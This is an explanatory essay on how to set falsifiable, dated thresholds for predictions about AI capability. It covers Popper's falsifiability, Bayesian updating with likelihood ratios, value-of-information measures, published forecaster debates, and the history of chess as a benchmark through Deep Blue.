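# Choosing a falsifiable threshold for predictions about AI capability

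## What it means to set a threshold for AI in advance

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), a threshold is an achievement with a deadline, which someone sets in advance as evidence for or against a view of how fast the technology is advancing. People often call it a "line in the sand". Thresholds are needed because informed people disagree widely. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, reports that forecasts diverge sharply on whether and how soon AI will replace workers, including forecasts about "drop-in remote workers", AIs that an employer could take on, brief and manage like a remote colleague. Much of the talk is also too vague to check. Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, object to the refrain that AI will "change everything" because the people who repeat it are imagining change on two entirely different scales.

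Suppose two colleagues disagree about the future of AI. One thinks it will remain a tool that people operate, and the other thinks it will soon do most office work by itself. The sceptic says, "If an AI holds a remote full-time job within two years, I will change my mind."

The colleagues are invented, but a published conversation contains a similar example. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra questions the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan about his view that the outside world limits the pace of AI development, since systems must fail in real conditions before they improve. A commenter in the forum thread *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* points to Narayanan's concession in that conversation that he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026.

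### The parts of a threshold

A usable threshold has five parts: the achievement, the system that must achieve it, the conditions, the deadline, and the belief being tested. The sceptic's sentence gives only a rough achievement and deadline, and leaves the listener to fill in the other three.

The achievement has to be something an outsider could observe. "AI becomes truly intelligent" does not meet that requirement. *What to Do If You Take AGI Seriously* (2026), a guide for general readers written with an AI model's help, comes closer. It lists things that would change its author's mind, including a model that completes a multi-week software project in an unfamiliar codebase while people correct fewer than 5% of its steps.

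The choice of system matters because AI programs differ greatly in breadth. A general-purpose model, such as the large language models behind chatbots like ChatGPT, is a single program that can do many kinds of task, including drafting a letter, writing code and answering a legal question. A narrow system does one kind of task. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) contrasts language models with AlphaFold, a program that transformed the study of protein folding and won its creators a Nobel Prize, and notes that some people might still regard such programs as "souped-up supercomputers". If a firm filled a bookkeeping post with forty narrow programs and a technician to keep them running, the sceptic could fairly refuse to count it only if the terms had specified one general-purpose model from the start.

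Conditions cover the help, money, time and number of attempts that the AI may have, and the setting in which it works. The setting alone can change whether a prediction counts as true. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), an essay in the magazine Asterisk that two opposed camps wrote together, gives an example. *AI 2027* is a scenario of very rapid change, while *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Both camps expected AI systems to do well on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. Both also said they would not be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. A human travel agent may pick an inconvenient departure time but does not book the wrong city. "An AI can book flights"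 could therefore be true on a benchmark but false on an airline's website in the same month.

The deadline needs to be a calendar date, because "within two years" refers to a later date each time someone repeats it. Without a fixed date, two colleagues who disagree about a prediction never have to concede, because either can always reply "not yet."

That leaves the belief at stake, which is easy to omit because it seems obvious. Change one's mind about what? In most of these disputes the answer involves artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Definitions vary, and the differences are large:

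- *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay from around the start of 2025, defines AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace humans in more than 95% of economic activity, including jobs that do not exist yet.
- The Asterisk essay uses "strong AGI" for "humans in the cloud": systems that learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans.
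- Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, prefers the term "powerful AI". As Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* relates, its criteria include intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines.

A system that could outthink Nobel laureates but not install a boiler might meet Anthropic's intellectual criterion yet fall well short of performing 95% of economic activity. An AI doing a remote job would count differently toward each definition.

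The belief is usually a timeline, meaning a person's probability distribution over when a given level of AI will arrive. Forecasters often summarise a timeline by its median, the date by which they think arrival is as likely as not. In November 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, put their medians for strong AGI at 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively. Their medians were 2028, 2031 and 2031 when they published the scenario that April. A sceptic who promises to change their mind should be able to say which number would change, and by roughly how much.

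### Falsifiability, and why forecasts mostly escape it

The philosopher of science Karl Popper (1902–1994) did most to establish the demand that a claim be open to refutation. He held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. His favourite example was Einstein's general relativity, which predicted how far the sun would shift the apparent positions of stars. Newtonian physics gave a different figure, and Arthur Eddington's observations during the 1919 eclipse could have contradicted Einstein's. Psychoanalysis faced no such test, because its defenders could explain a man who drowned a child as easily as a man who dived in to save one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* quotes his rule that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand", including agreement on which observable situations would refute the theory. A threshold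 for AI set in advance applies that rule to an argument between people.

Popper's logic also explains why a prediction needs a deadline. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* uses unicorns to show why a bare claim of existence cannot be refuted. Nobody can prove that unicorns do not exist, because there might be one somewhere nobody has looked. "An AI will some day hold a remote job" has the same form. Adding "by 31 December 2028" makes the claim refutable, because the date can pass without an AI holding such a job. Even then, somebody must accept that the observation occurred. Popper compared this step to a jury's verdict, which people reach under agreed rules and can later overturn. If the two colleagues cannot agree on what would count as an AI holding a job, they have no test, even with a deadline.

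Few careful forecasters make claims that a single event can refute. One AI holding a remote job in 2028 would refute the claim that no AI will do so before 2029. But neither outcome would refute a forecast that gives the event a 30% chance by 2028, because events with a 30% chance often happen, and the forecaster already said that this one probably would not. Popper recognised this difficulty. A fair coin can land heads fifty times running, and since the probability of that is tiny but not zero, no finite run of tosses strictly contradicts the claim that the coin is fair. His answer was that scientists must decide, as a matter of method, to treat extremely improbable results as though the theory forbade them.

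That answer works for coins, which anyone can toss thousands of times, but poorly for AGI, which will arrive for the first time only once. An observer can still score a forecaster over many separate questions. About thirty of every hundred events that the forecaster rates at 30% should occur. A forecast about one threshold adds a single result to that record.

Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 is a current example. The Redwood Research post expects it to be "clearly falsified" by the middle of 2027, but also asks what probability Anthropic assigns to it. An uneventful first half of 2027 would count heavily against the company's judgement if it meant that powerful AI was nearly certain, but would be close to what it expected if it meant one chance in four.

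Some of Popper's critics, including Richard Jeffrey, held that conclusive falsification is as hard to achieve as conclusive proof, and that scientists in practice ask how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. That describes disputes about AI better than Popper's account does. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering) reports nearly doubling the probability of full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2028, from around 15% to a little under 30%, while warning that these guesses are unstable. Nothing had refuted the earlier estimate, but the author had seen AI progress that was more probable on a faster timeline than on a slower one. Passing a threshold normally has the same effect. It shifts a belief by an amount that depends on how surprising the result is under each view, and it rarely disproves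 a view outright.

### Four uses that pull apart

People set thresholds to define AGI, measure progress, settle bets and commit themselves to changing their minds. A threshold that serves one of these purposes well can serve another badly, and much confusion comes from using a threshold for a purpose it wasn't designed for.

A definition of AGI has to pick out the right systems, but it does not have to be quick to check. "More than 95% of economic activity" is reasonable as a definition because it was meant to mark the point at which world-changing effects might begin. It would be nearly useless as a warning sign, since anyone who waited for the economic statistics would learn of AGI only after it had arrived. Regulation and inertia could also keep AI out of workplaces long after it was able to do the work. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* therefore proposes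 other signs to watch for, such as AIs that can draft a marketing campaign from material scattered across a company's files, or at least one fundamentally new technique a year.

Measuring progress requires a scale that registers change every few months. One such scale is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long skilled people take. The time horizon tracks improvement well, but even a long one may not show that an AI can hold a job. In *Thomas Kwa's Shortform*, Kwa is asked whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a person's job independently. Kwa replies that there is no right answer, because the tasks behind the measure are self-contained and none involves repeated exchanges with a human, whereas most human work that lasts for months requires collaboration.

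A bet should be worded so that two people who want opposite outcomes will agree on who won. A chess game can settle a bet in an afternoon. A bet on whether an AI will produce "a useful and novel scientific idea" may never be settled because, as RAND points out, both adjectives are fuzzy in practice and researchers judge importance partly by taste and fashion. A judge who relies on public evidence may also have to wait if, as Redwood Research notes, a company keeps its most powerful system in-house.

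Someone who only wants to discipline their own opinion can be much less formal. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher picked tasks from their own work, spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get AIs to do each one, and forecast when an AI would succeed on its first try. An attempt counted as a success if the researcher would personally use the output. A stranger couldn't use that standard to settle a bet, but it is closely tied to what the researcher wanted to know.

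A personal threshold needs a crux, a question whose answer would change the person's mind about the larger dispute. Cruxes are hard to find, and even a dramatic milestone may not be one. A commenter on the early-2025 essay proposed a milestone in which, by January 2027, AI automates the vast majority of a research engineer's job at a leading AI company and makes the company's researchers as productive as if they worked ten times faster. The commenter gave this about a 20% chance and asked whether it would much change the author's view of AGI by 2030, suspecting that it would not. Asking that question beforehand is easy and can spare both sides two years of waiting for a result that would not change one side's mind.

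In July 2025, several members of the two camps behind the Asterisk essay spent two days at a workshop looking for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed. To their surprise, they failed to find any. They disagreed widely about the long run but hardly at all about the next few years, so almost any threshold with a short deadline would have left both camps' views unchanged.

### The trade-off between strict and weak tests

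Their overlap also shows the central difficulty in choosing a threshold. An AI is unlikely to pass a strict test unless it is broadly capable, but it could well pass a weak test without broad capability. The sceptic's remote job is meant as a strict test. If an AI did all of such a job for months under ordinary management, the sceptic would have real reason to reconsider.

Missing the deadline is much weaker evidence than meeting it. Even the *AI 2027* team, who are among the best-known advocates of short timelines, agreed in late 2025 that the world would probably look much the same in early 2029, with humans still doing most jobs. Putting one AI in one post is a far smaller change than having AI do most jobs, so if no AI held the post after two years, that would count somewhat against their view, but an optimist could fairly say that it doesn't count for much.

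Benchmarks have the opposite fault. Their scores arrive within months and leave little room for argument, but they may give a sceptic no reason to change their mind. Both camps thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would match or beat human experts on essentially every capability benchmark that the leading companies were then citing. Yet Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, held that even superhuman scores on a software benchmark would not show that AI could replace software engineers.

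A partial remedy is to name one sign that would shorten a timeline and another that would lengthen it. *What to Do If You Take AGI Seriously* does this over a window of 18 to 24 months. The software project with few human corrections would bring the author's timeline forward, while a year or more without improvement on real-world tasks, across several laboratories, would push it back. The sceptical colleague could keep the remote job as the event that would force them to change their mind, and ask the optimist to name a result, due well before the two years are up, whose absence would count as strongly against the optimist's view.

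## How far a result should move a forecast

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the amount a belief should change when new evidence arrives. Applying it to a threshold takes three numbers: how probable a view seems before the deadline, how probable a pass is if that view is right, and how probable a pass is if the rival view is right. For the two colleagues, the optimist's view is "fast progress" and the sceptic's is "slow progress". Suppose the sceptic gives fast progress a 30% chance.

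### Passing and failing

The rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that something is true with the probability that it is false. A 30% chance is odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Updating then takes one multiplication:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the result is under fast progress than under slow progress. Every threshold has two such ratios, one for each outcome. If *a* is the probability of a pass under fast progress and *b* is the probability of a pass under slow progress, the ratio is *a* / *b* for a pass and (1 − *a*) / (1 − *b*) for a failure.

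Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of holding the remote job within two years if progress is fast and a 1% chance if progress is slow. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.30 / 0.01 = 30, which raises the sceptic's probability of fast progress from 30% (odds of 0.43) to 93% (odds of about 12.9). A failure has a ratio of 0.70 / 0.99, or about 0.71, which lowers that probability only from 30% to 23%.

A pass here would be strong evidence of fast progress, because passes are very rare when progress is slow. A failure would be strong evidence of slow progress only if fast progress almost guaranteed a pass, but even fast progress misses the deadline seven times in ten. Doctors face the same problem when they order tests to confirm or rule out a disease. The article *Subjectivity of pre-test probability value* stresses that before ordering a test, doctors want to know how far its result could change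 the probability of disease.

An optimist who wants a test that could count against them should choose something they are nearly sure will happen, even if it is dull. In one online discussion, a questioner asked a forecaster whose median for AGI was about seven years away to name the most impressive things that would change the forecaster's mind if they didn't happen within three to five years. The forecaster chose AI succeeding at 70% of ordinary software tasks that take a good engineer eight hours. The questioner was surprised by such a modest choice. Automating all AI research and development would be far more impressive, but the forecaster gave it only about a 35% chance within five years, so its absence was already the more likely outcome.

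Before the deadline, the expected rise in a person's forecast must equal the expected fall. The sceptic's overall probability of a pass is 0.30 × 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.01, or 9.7%. The sceptic therefore has a 9.7% chance of moving up by about 63 percentage points and a 90.3% chance of moving down by about 6.7, and each chance multiplied by its movement comes to 6.1 points. The same holds for every threshold, because a person's present belief is the average of the beliefs they might hold afterwards, weighted by their probabilities. If the sceptic expected to end up at 40% on average, they would already have reason to raise their forecast from 30% to 40%.

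Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) checked whether real forecasts behave this way in *CruxBench*. They used Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events and a contract's price serves as a probability. In 2,088 cases, they compared the price of a long-range question shortly before and shortly after a related event. They sorted the cases into ten groups by starting price, and in every group the average later price was within one percentage point of the average earlier one.

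If passing a test by its deadline would make an optimist more confident in fast progress, then missing the deadline must make them at least slightly less confident, unless they thought a pass was impossible.

### Comparing three thresholds

The table applies the same arithmetic to a remote job, a piece of new mathematics and strong chess play. The probabilities of a pass are illustrative, not estimates for real systems. In each row, the sceptic starts with a 30% belief in fast progress.

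| Threshold (illustrative) | Pass if fast | Pass if slow | Likelihood ratio, pass | Likelihood ratio, failure | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure | Mean absolute shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote job | 0.30 | 0.01 | 30 | 0.71 | 93% | 23% | 12 points |
| New mathematics | 0.80 | 0.30 | 2.7 | 0.29 | 53% | 11% | 21 points |
| Chess | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.1 | 0.33 | 32% | 12.5% | 4 points |

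The mean absolute shift is the average size of the change in the forecast, up or down, weighted by the probability of each result. Chess scores low on this measure because a pass is likely on either view. A failure at chess would move the sceptic's forecast a good deal, but it has only a 12% chance.

New mathematics scores higher than the job on this measure, even though passing the job test is much stronger evidence. If *p* is the belief beforehand and *a* and *b* are the two pass probabilities, the mean absolute shift is 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (*a* − *b*). With *p* at 30%, 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*) is 0.42 for every threshold, so only the gap between the pass probabilities varies. That gap is 0.29 for the job, 0.50 for new mathematics and 0.10 for chess. The likelihood ratio for a pass depends on *a* divided by *b*, whereas the mean shift depends on *a* minus *b*. A threshold with pass probabilities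 of 0.0030 and 0.0001 also has a ratio of 30, but its result would almost never move a forecast by much.

Dai and colleagues note that measures of informativeness can rank the same questions differently, and that likelihood ratios ignore how probable the event is. They instead use the value of information, which is the average amount by which an answer reduces uncertainty, measured in bits. A 50% belief carries one bit of uncertainty and a certain belief carries none. The sceptic at 30% starts with 0.88 bits. The job threshold would remove 0.14 bits on average, new mathematics 0.16 and chess 0.02. The job threshold comes much closer to mathematics than it did in percentage points, because this measure gives more weight to changes near certainty, and only the job threshold could take the sceptic as far as 93%. Someone choosing a threshold should use one of these averages, then use the likelihood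 ratio to update the forecast once the result is known.

A single result can also increase uncertainty. A pass in mathematics would move the sceptic from 30% to 53%, which is close to a coin toss. *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing* describes a screening test result that raises the probability of a disease from 0.005 to 0.5. The result gives the doctor 2.8 bits of information but raises the doctor's uncertainty from 0.045 bits to 1 bit. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, wrote in a reply to a reader that a year of new data should reduce its uncertainty on average but could easily increase it, particularly if AI turned out to be further away, because the possible dates would then spread over more years.

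Changing the deadline can reverse the ranking. Suppose the colleagues extend the job's deadline until a pass has a probability of 0.60 under fast progress, while the figure for slow progress stays at 0.01. A pass would now raise the sceptic's probability of fast progress to 96%, and a failure would lower it to 15%. The mean shift would double to about 25 points, more than for new mathematics. A strict test with a short deadline is weak mainly because AI will probably fail it whichever view is right. With a later deadline, both colleagues have to wait longer, and AI would also have more chance of passing under slow progress. But if that chance rose to 0.05, the mean shift would still be about 23 points.

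The 0.01 for the job needs more argument than any other number in the table, because the 93% depends on it. If the true figure were 0.03, a pass would move the sceptic only to 81%, although the mean shift would barely change. A sceptic who has just lost will be tempted to decide that an AI could always have held such a job without much broad ability. Writing the number down beforehand removes that temptation, or at least makes any later change to the estimate visible.

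### Three forecasters and the same question

Forecasters seldom publish the probabilities needed for this arithmetic, but their medians can supply rough ones. In *AI Timelines* (November 2023), Habryka hosted a three-hour written debate between Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI; Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy; and Ege Erdil, then at the research group Epoch. Each had spent at least hundreds of hours on the subject. Kokotajlo gave a median of 4 years until AI could replace 99% of the jobs that people did fully remotely in 2023, while Cotra gave 13 years and Erdil 40.

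The chance a forecaster gives to the event happening within two years depends on both their median and how they spread probability over time. The simplest assumption is that the chance is the same every year until the event happens. With a median of *m* years, the chance within two years is then 1 − 0.5^(2/*m*), which gives about 29% for Kokotajlo, 10% for Cotra and 3% for Erdil.

None of the three believed in a constant yearly chance. Kokotajlo and Cotra both tied progress to computing power, which companies could still increase rapidly by buying more existing chips. Within a few years, further growth would depend on expanding the chip industry. Kokotajlo thought transformative AI would probably arrive before then, while Cotra thought it would probably arrive afterwards. Their yearly chances therefore rose and fell with the supply of chips. A constant chance would also make AI as likely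 to automate nearly all remote work in 2024 as in any later year, which is hard to believe because systems then were about as capable as GPT-4.

For Erdil the error probably goes the other way, and the 3% implied by his median is too low. He gave a 50% chance that models based on computing power had captured most of what mattered, and said that if he were sure of those models he would agree with Cotra. Giving Cotra's 10% half the weight yields 5%, even if the other half adds nothing.

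At one point in the debate, Kokotajlo put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 50%, Cotra at 20% and Erdil at 6%. Over three to four years, the constant-chance formula gives 41–50%, 15–19% and 5–7%, respectively. This is only a rough check, because AGI is not the same event as automating 99% of remote jobs, but it suggests that the formula did not badly misrepresent their views over that span.

A bigger problem with using these figures for the sceptic's threshold is that they are for a different event. An AI that can replace 99% of remote jobs could presumably hold one of them, but an AI could hold one undemanding job long before it could replace that many. The figures are therefore closer to minimum chances of an AI holding a single job, provided that some employer is willing to take it on.

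The fast view here is Kokotajlo's 29% chance that AI would be able to replace 99% of remote jobs within two years, and the slow view is Erdil's 3%. The two years ended in November 2025, and AI could not yet do this. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.71 / 0.97, or 0.73. An observer who had thought the two forecasters equally likely to be right should have lowered Kokotajlo's probability of being right from 50% to about 42%. These numbers are close to those in the job row of the table.

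The participants also produced some likelihood ratios of their own. Kokotajlo wrote a six-stage scenario, from a better model in early 2024 to superintelligent AI in late 2026, and asked how each stage would change the others' belief in AGI by 2027. In the fourth stage, set in the third quarter of 2025, millions of people treat an AI as a co-worker and assistant. In the fifth, set in early 2026, AI does its parent company's machine-learning research while people mostly watch.

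| Belief in AGI by 2027 | At the start | After stage four | After stage five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 50% | 90% | 95% |
| Cotra | 20% | 75% | 87% |
| Erdil | 6% | 30% | 95% |

The first four stages together multiply Kokotajlo's odds by 9, Cotra's by 12 and Erdil's by about 7. The three would have updated by similar amounts on the same events, and most of their disagreement came from their starting odds. The fifth stage multiplies Kokotajlo's and Cotra's odds by about 2, but Erdil's by 44.

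Erdil explained that an AI "basically doing all the work" of running a laboratory would almost certainly be AGI already. Another participant had understood the stage to cover only research, with people still managing the AIs. Erdil said that on that reading he might raise his forecast only slightly or not at all. A likelihood ratio of 44 could therefore fall to about 1, depending on how much of the laboratory's work one sentence covered.

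### How the three see it now

By January 2025, Cotra wrote in a comment on the debate, her timelines had become "substantially shorter". Around the time of the debate she had begun funding benchmarks made of tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours, and she expected AI to need two to three years to master them. After about a year, AI seemed on course to do it in 12 to 18 months. She also saw signs that the gains were carrying over into real use, though she found this harder to judge. She had all this evidence before the deadline for the 99% question, and forecasters will usually have some other evidence to go on before a threshold's date.

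Cotra has since moved to METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a conversation with the technology writer Timothy B. Lee, she discusses "self-sufficient AI", meaning AI that could keep growing its own population if every human died. According to the magazine's introduction, she thinks it is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it might never happen. That milestone involves robots and factories as well as office work, so a forecast for it cannot simply replace her old 13-year median.

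Kokotajlo now forecasts when AI will reach a milestone called Automated Coder, at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's next update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), shortened the forecast slightly again. It estimates that AI has advanced at 70–90% of the speed described in *AI 2027*, and calculates that Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at a steady 75%. These dates assume that only technical difficulty slows development. An AI that replaces programmers need not replace 99% of remote workers, but Kokotajlo evidently still expects very rapid change.

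Erdil's 40-year median is harder to update. A later reviewer of the debate instead compared events with Erdil's written picture of the future, in which individual laboratories earned around $30 billion a year after a decade. The reviewer calculated from OpenAI's 2024 revenue that a laboratory might reach that level in 2026, and concluded that AI was advancing substantially faster than in Erdil's median scenario. But revenue is only weak evidence of whether AI can do 99% of remote jobs, and Erdil had always expected AI to have a large economic effect. He doubted whether it would overcome lasting weaknesses, such as poor transfer of learning from one kind of problem to a very different one.

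That doubt was nearly a crux. Erdil said that if he saw AI transfer its learning in this way, his timelines would look more like Cotra's. Cotra's would move towards Kokotajlo's. But neither expected to see it within a few years, and Kokotajlo did not think AI needed it to speed up research. Like the remote job with a two-year deadline, strong transfer would therefore have moved two of the three a long way if it appeared, but nobody very far if it didn't.

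### Finding a threshold that divides two people

In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, Steve Newman writes two scenarios and looks for where they diverge. One is the slowest course of AI progress that seemed defensible, leaving aside catastrophes and deliberate pauses, and the other is the fastest.

In the slow story, models keep scoring impressively in mathematics and programming, but they improve only on self-contained problems with clear right answers. Agents, AIs that pursue a goal on their own over a long period, do poorly because they cannot find the information they need or tell when to revise a plan. AI makes AI researchers only about twice as productive, and nothing changes drastically by 2035. In the fast story, developers extend their training methods to problems without clear answers, machine-generated training data makes up for the shortage of human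 writing, and agents become widely useful in 2026. Even in the fast story, Newman had trouble imagining AGI before the end of 2028 without several lucky breakthroughs.

Benchmark scores rise in both the fast and slow scenarios, so they do little to show which is right. Agents that work for hours on the open internet, and adoption by people who are not enthusiasts, are expected mainly in the fast scenario. If that scenario was right, Newman expected major progress on many such signs in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026. Slow adoption by ordinary businesses is a less useful sign. Newman would not count it as evidence against the fast scenario if regulation was the cause and AI development continued unhindered.

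The stories do not come with probabilities, and they differ more than most two people's expectations do. Two colleagues would do better to write down what each expects over the next few years, and then estimate how likely each event they disagree about would be if the other's view were right. The participants in Habryka's debate ended by proposing something similar, in which several people write sequences of events and the others forecast how each event would change their minds.

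The Forecasting Research Institute has developed a formal procedure for estimating how far an event would move a forecast. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and related risks and three "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. They asked each person for the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They then asked for events that were at least 10% likely to happen before a nearer date and would change that probability a great deal. The answers form a conditional tree, a diagram whose branches show how far each event would change the probability of the final outcome.

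The team turned these ideas into 75 questions with definite answers. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and what they would believe about extinction if it did or did not happen. The team used these estimates to calculate each question's value of information. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

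The absolute values were small. The best interview question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and meeting an ineffectual response, would have removed 6.3% of the forecasters' uncertainty on average, and the best platform question would have removed 0.28%. The illustrative two-year job threshold removes about 16% of the sceptic's uncertainty, so a real crux may well be weaker than an invented one suggests. The evidence is limited because only eight people made the forecasts, and they spent no more than a minute on some of them.

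Interviewees tended to propose dramatic, improbable events when milder, likelier ones might have been more informative. McCaslin and colleagues suspect that their interview technique encouraged this, and they admit that they should have asked how probable each event was. When writing the final questions, they sometimes dropped conditions to make an event more likely. Conditions could also be dropped from the remote job test, since each extra one makes a pass more convincing but less likely.

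A question can be informative for two people without bringing their forecasts closer together. The institute therefore has a second measure, the value of discrimination, which is how much two people expect an answer to reduce their disagreement. It can be negative. Suppose the optimist gives fast progress a 60% chance, a firmer sceptic gives it 10%, and both accept the pass probabilities in the table. If AI passes the mathematics threshold, the optimist rises to 80% and the sceptic to 23%, so the gap between them grows from 50 points to 57. If it fails, they fall to 30% and 3%, and the gap shrinks to 27. If AI passes the job threshold, they rise to 98% and 77%, and the gap shrinks to 21. If it fails, the gap shrinks to 44.

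People who agree about the likelihood ratios multiply their odds by the same number, so the result cannot remove a disagreement that came from their starting odds. It brings their probabilities together only when it is strong enough to push both close to 0% or both close to 100%. The more promising thresholds are often those on which the two colleagues disagree about the likelihood ratio or the chance of a pass. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* recommends comparing such forecasts directly, since one person can adopt the structure of another's reasoning, put in their own probabilities and see what forecast results. The two colleagues can do this by exchanging the same few numbers for each candidate threshold before they choose one.

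People who work together to resolve a disagreement may still not change their beliefs. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people to look for the questions resolving by 2030 that would most change their beliefs about AI risk. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier tournament in which four months of argument, with incentives to persuade, did not materially change either side's beliefs. Scholars who design experiments jointly with their opponents report changing their beliefs somewhat more. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% described a change of belief and 24% described none, while most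 of the rest said it was complicated.

Even when a question is about a well-chosen event, its wording can determine whether the answer is informative. Dai and colleagues asked AI models to propose questions whose answers would change a market's forecast. One forecast concerned whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 asked whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek-V3.1 asked whether a suspect would be both arrested and charged. When police arrested two suspects on 25 October, the market moved by 0.135 bits. Formal charges four days later moved it by 0.002 bits, because traders already knew most of what mattered. A threshold that requires a signed employment contract could have the same weakness if the AI has already spent months doing the work on trial.

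The models in that experiment were not very good at finding cruxes. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the eight, averaged 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for a moment picked at random. The best possible score was 0.129, though some of the gap between 0.016 and that score is due to luck.

Kokotajlo's group used to forecast Automated Coder from the time horizon, but nobody knows what task length would mean that engineers are dispensable, and people disagree strongly about how the trend will bend. The group now gives most weight to "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is 2 today and would be about 20 for Automated Coder. He expects the part above 1 to double every five months, so uplift would reach 20 in about 21 months. This indicator has a clearer finishing point than the time horizon, but it is harder to measure.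 Anthropic's staff estimated an uplift of 4 in an April 2026 survey, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considers too low. Uplift would therefore be of little use as a threshold to a sceptic and an optimist who each trusted a different one of these sources.

The discussion that followed the publication of *AI 2027* includes an example of two people finding a crux, a threshold that could move either of their forecasts. A defender of the scenario expected AI to program autonomously at a superhuman level by 2030, and a sceptic did not. The defender asked whether the sceptic also expected the time horizon for programming to level off over the following year instead of growing at least fourfold. The sceptic said yes, but was more confident that it would not grow sixteenfold in two years. The defender agreed that a faltering trend would significantly lengthen their own timeline.

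Another sceptic rejected it because they could easily imagine the trend continuing until AI passed METR's eight-hour tests, but expected the gains not to carry over into real work. For them, a rising time horizon was about as probable under slow progress as under fast progress, so its likelihood ratio was close to 1. They predicted instead that nobody would be able to put such a model in a software engineer's place, give it the information on the engineer's workstation, and reliably get a day's work out of it.

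## Chess and other tests with fixed rules

Strong chess play barely changed the sceptic's forecast in the table of likelihoods, because a narrow program can play strong chess whether AI progress is fast or slow. But for much of the twentieth century, many well-informed people thought only a broadly intelligent machine could play like a champion. Their reasoning contained a mistake that is easy to repeat with newer tests.

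### Why chess looked like a strict test

Chess became a benchmark for machine intelligence after Claude Shannon described in 1950 what a chess-playing machine would look like (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, 2026). In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a program would be world chess champion within ten years. In the mid-1970s the best programs still played only as well as good amateurs.

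*Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, includes ten questions and speculations about AI. One question is whether there will be chess programs that can beat anyone. Hofstadter answered no. He thought programs might come to beat anyone at chess, but they would be "programs of general intelligence", as temperamental as people. Such a program might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

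Hofstadter had evidence for this view from his friend Eliot Hearst, a chess champion and psychology professor. Experiments showed that strong players quickly recognise the kind of position and the strategy it calls for, whereas programs worked through enormous numbers of possible moves. Hearst argued that a program without a general ability to perceive patterns and abstract concepts would never match the best humans. If Hearst was right, a narrow program had almost no chance of passing, so a pass would have been overwhelming evidence of broad ability.

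### How Deep Blue won

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Bhaskar and colleagues describe its two main parts as a complex handwritten formula for scoring positions and a search method called alpha-beta pruning. The program plays out sequences of possible moves by both sides and scores the position at the end of each sequence. It then works backwards, assuming that each side chooses its best move, to find the move with the best guaranteed result.

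Pruning avoids most of the computation. Suppose the program has found a move that leaves it at least a pawn ahead against every reply. If it then tries a different move and finds a reply that loses it a rook, it can drop that move without examining the other replies, because the move is already worse than the first.

Deep Blue also had a guide to opening moves, and according to the Science History Institute its scoring drew on the chess knowledge of a human expert named Benjamin. The institute also reports that when the program once failed to work out a best move, a safeguard made it play one at random. Kasparov, the world's best player, could not tell that the move was random and took it for a sign of human intelligence.

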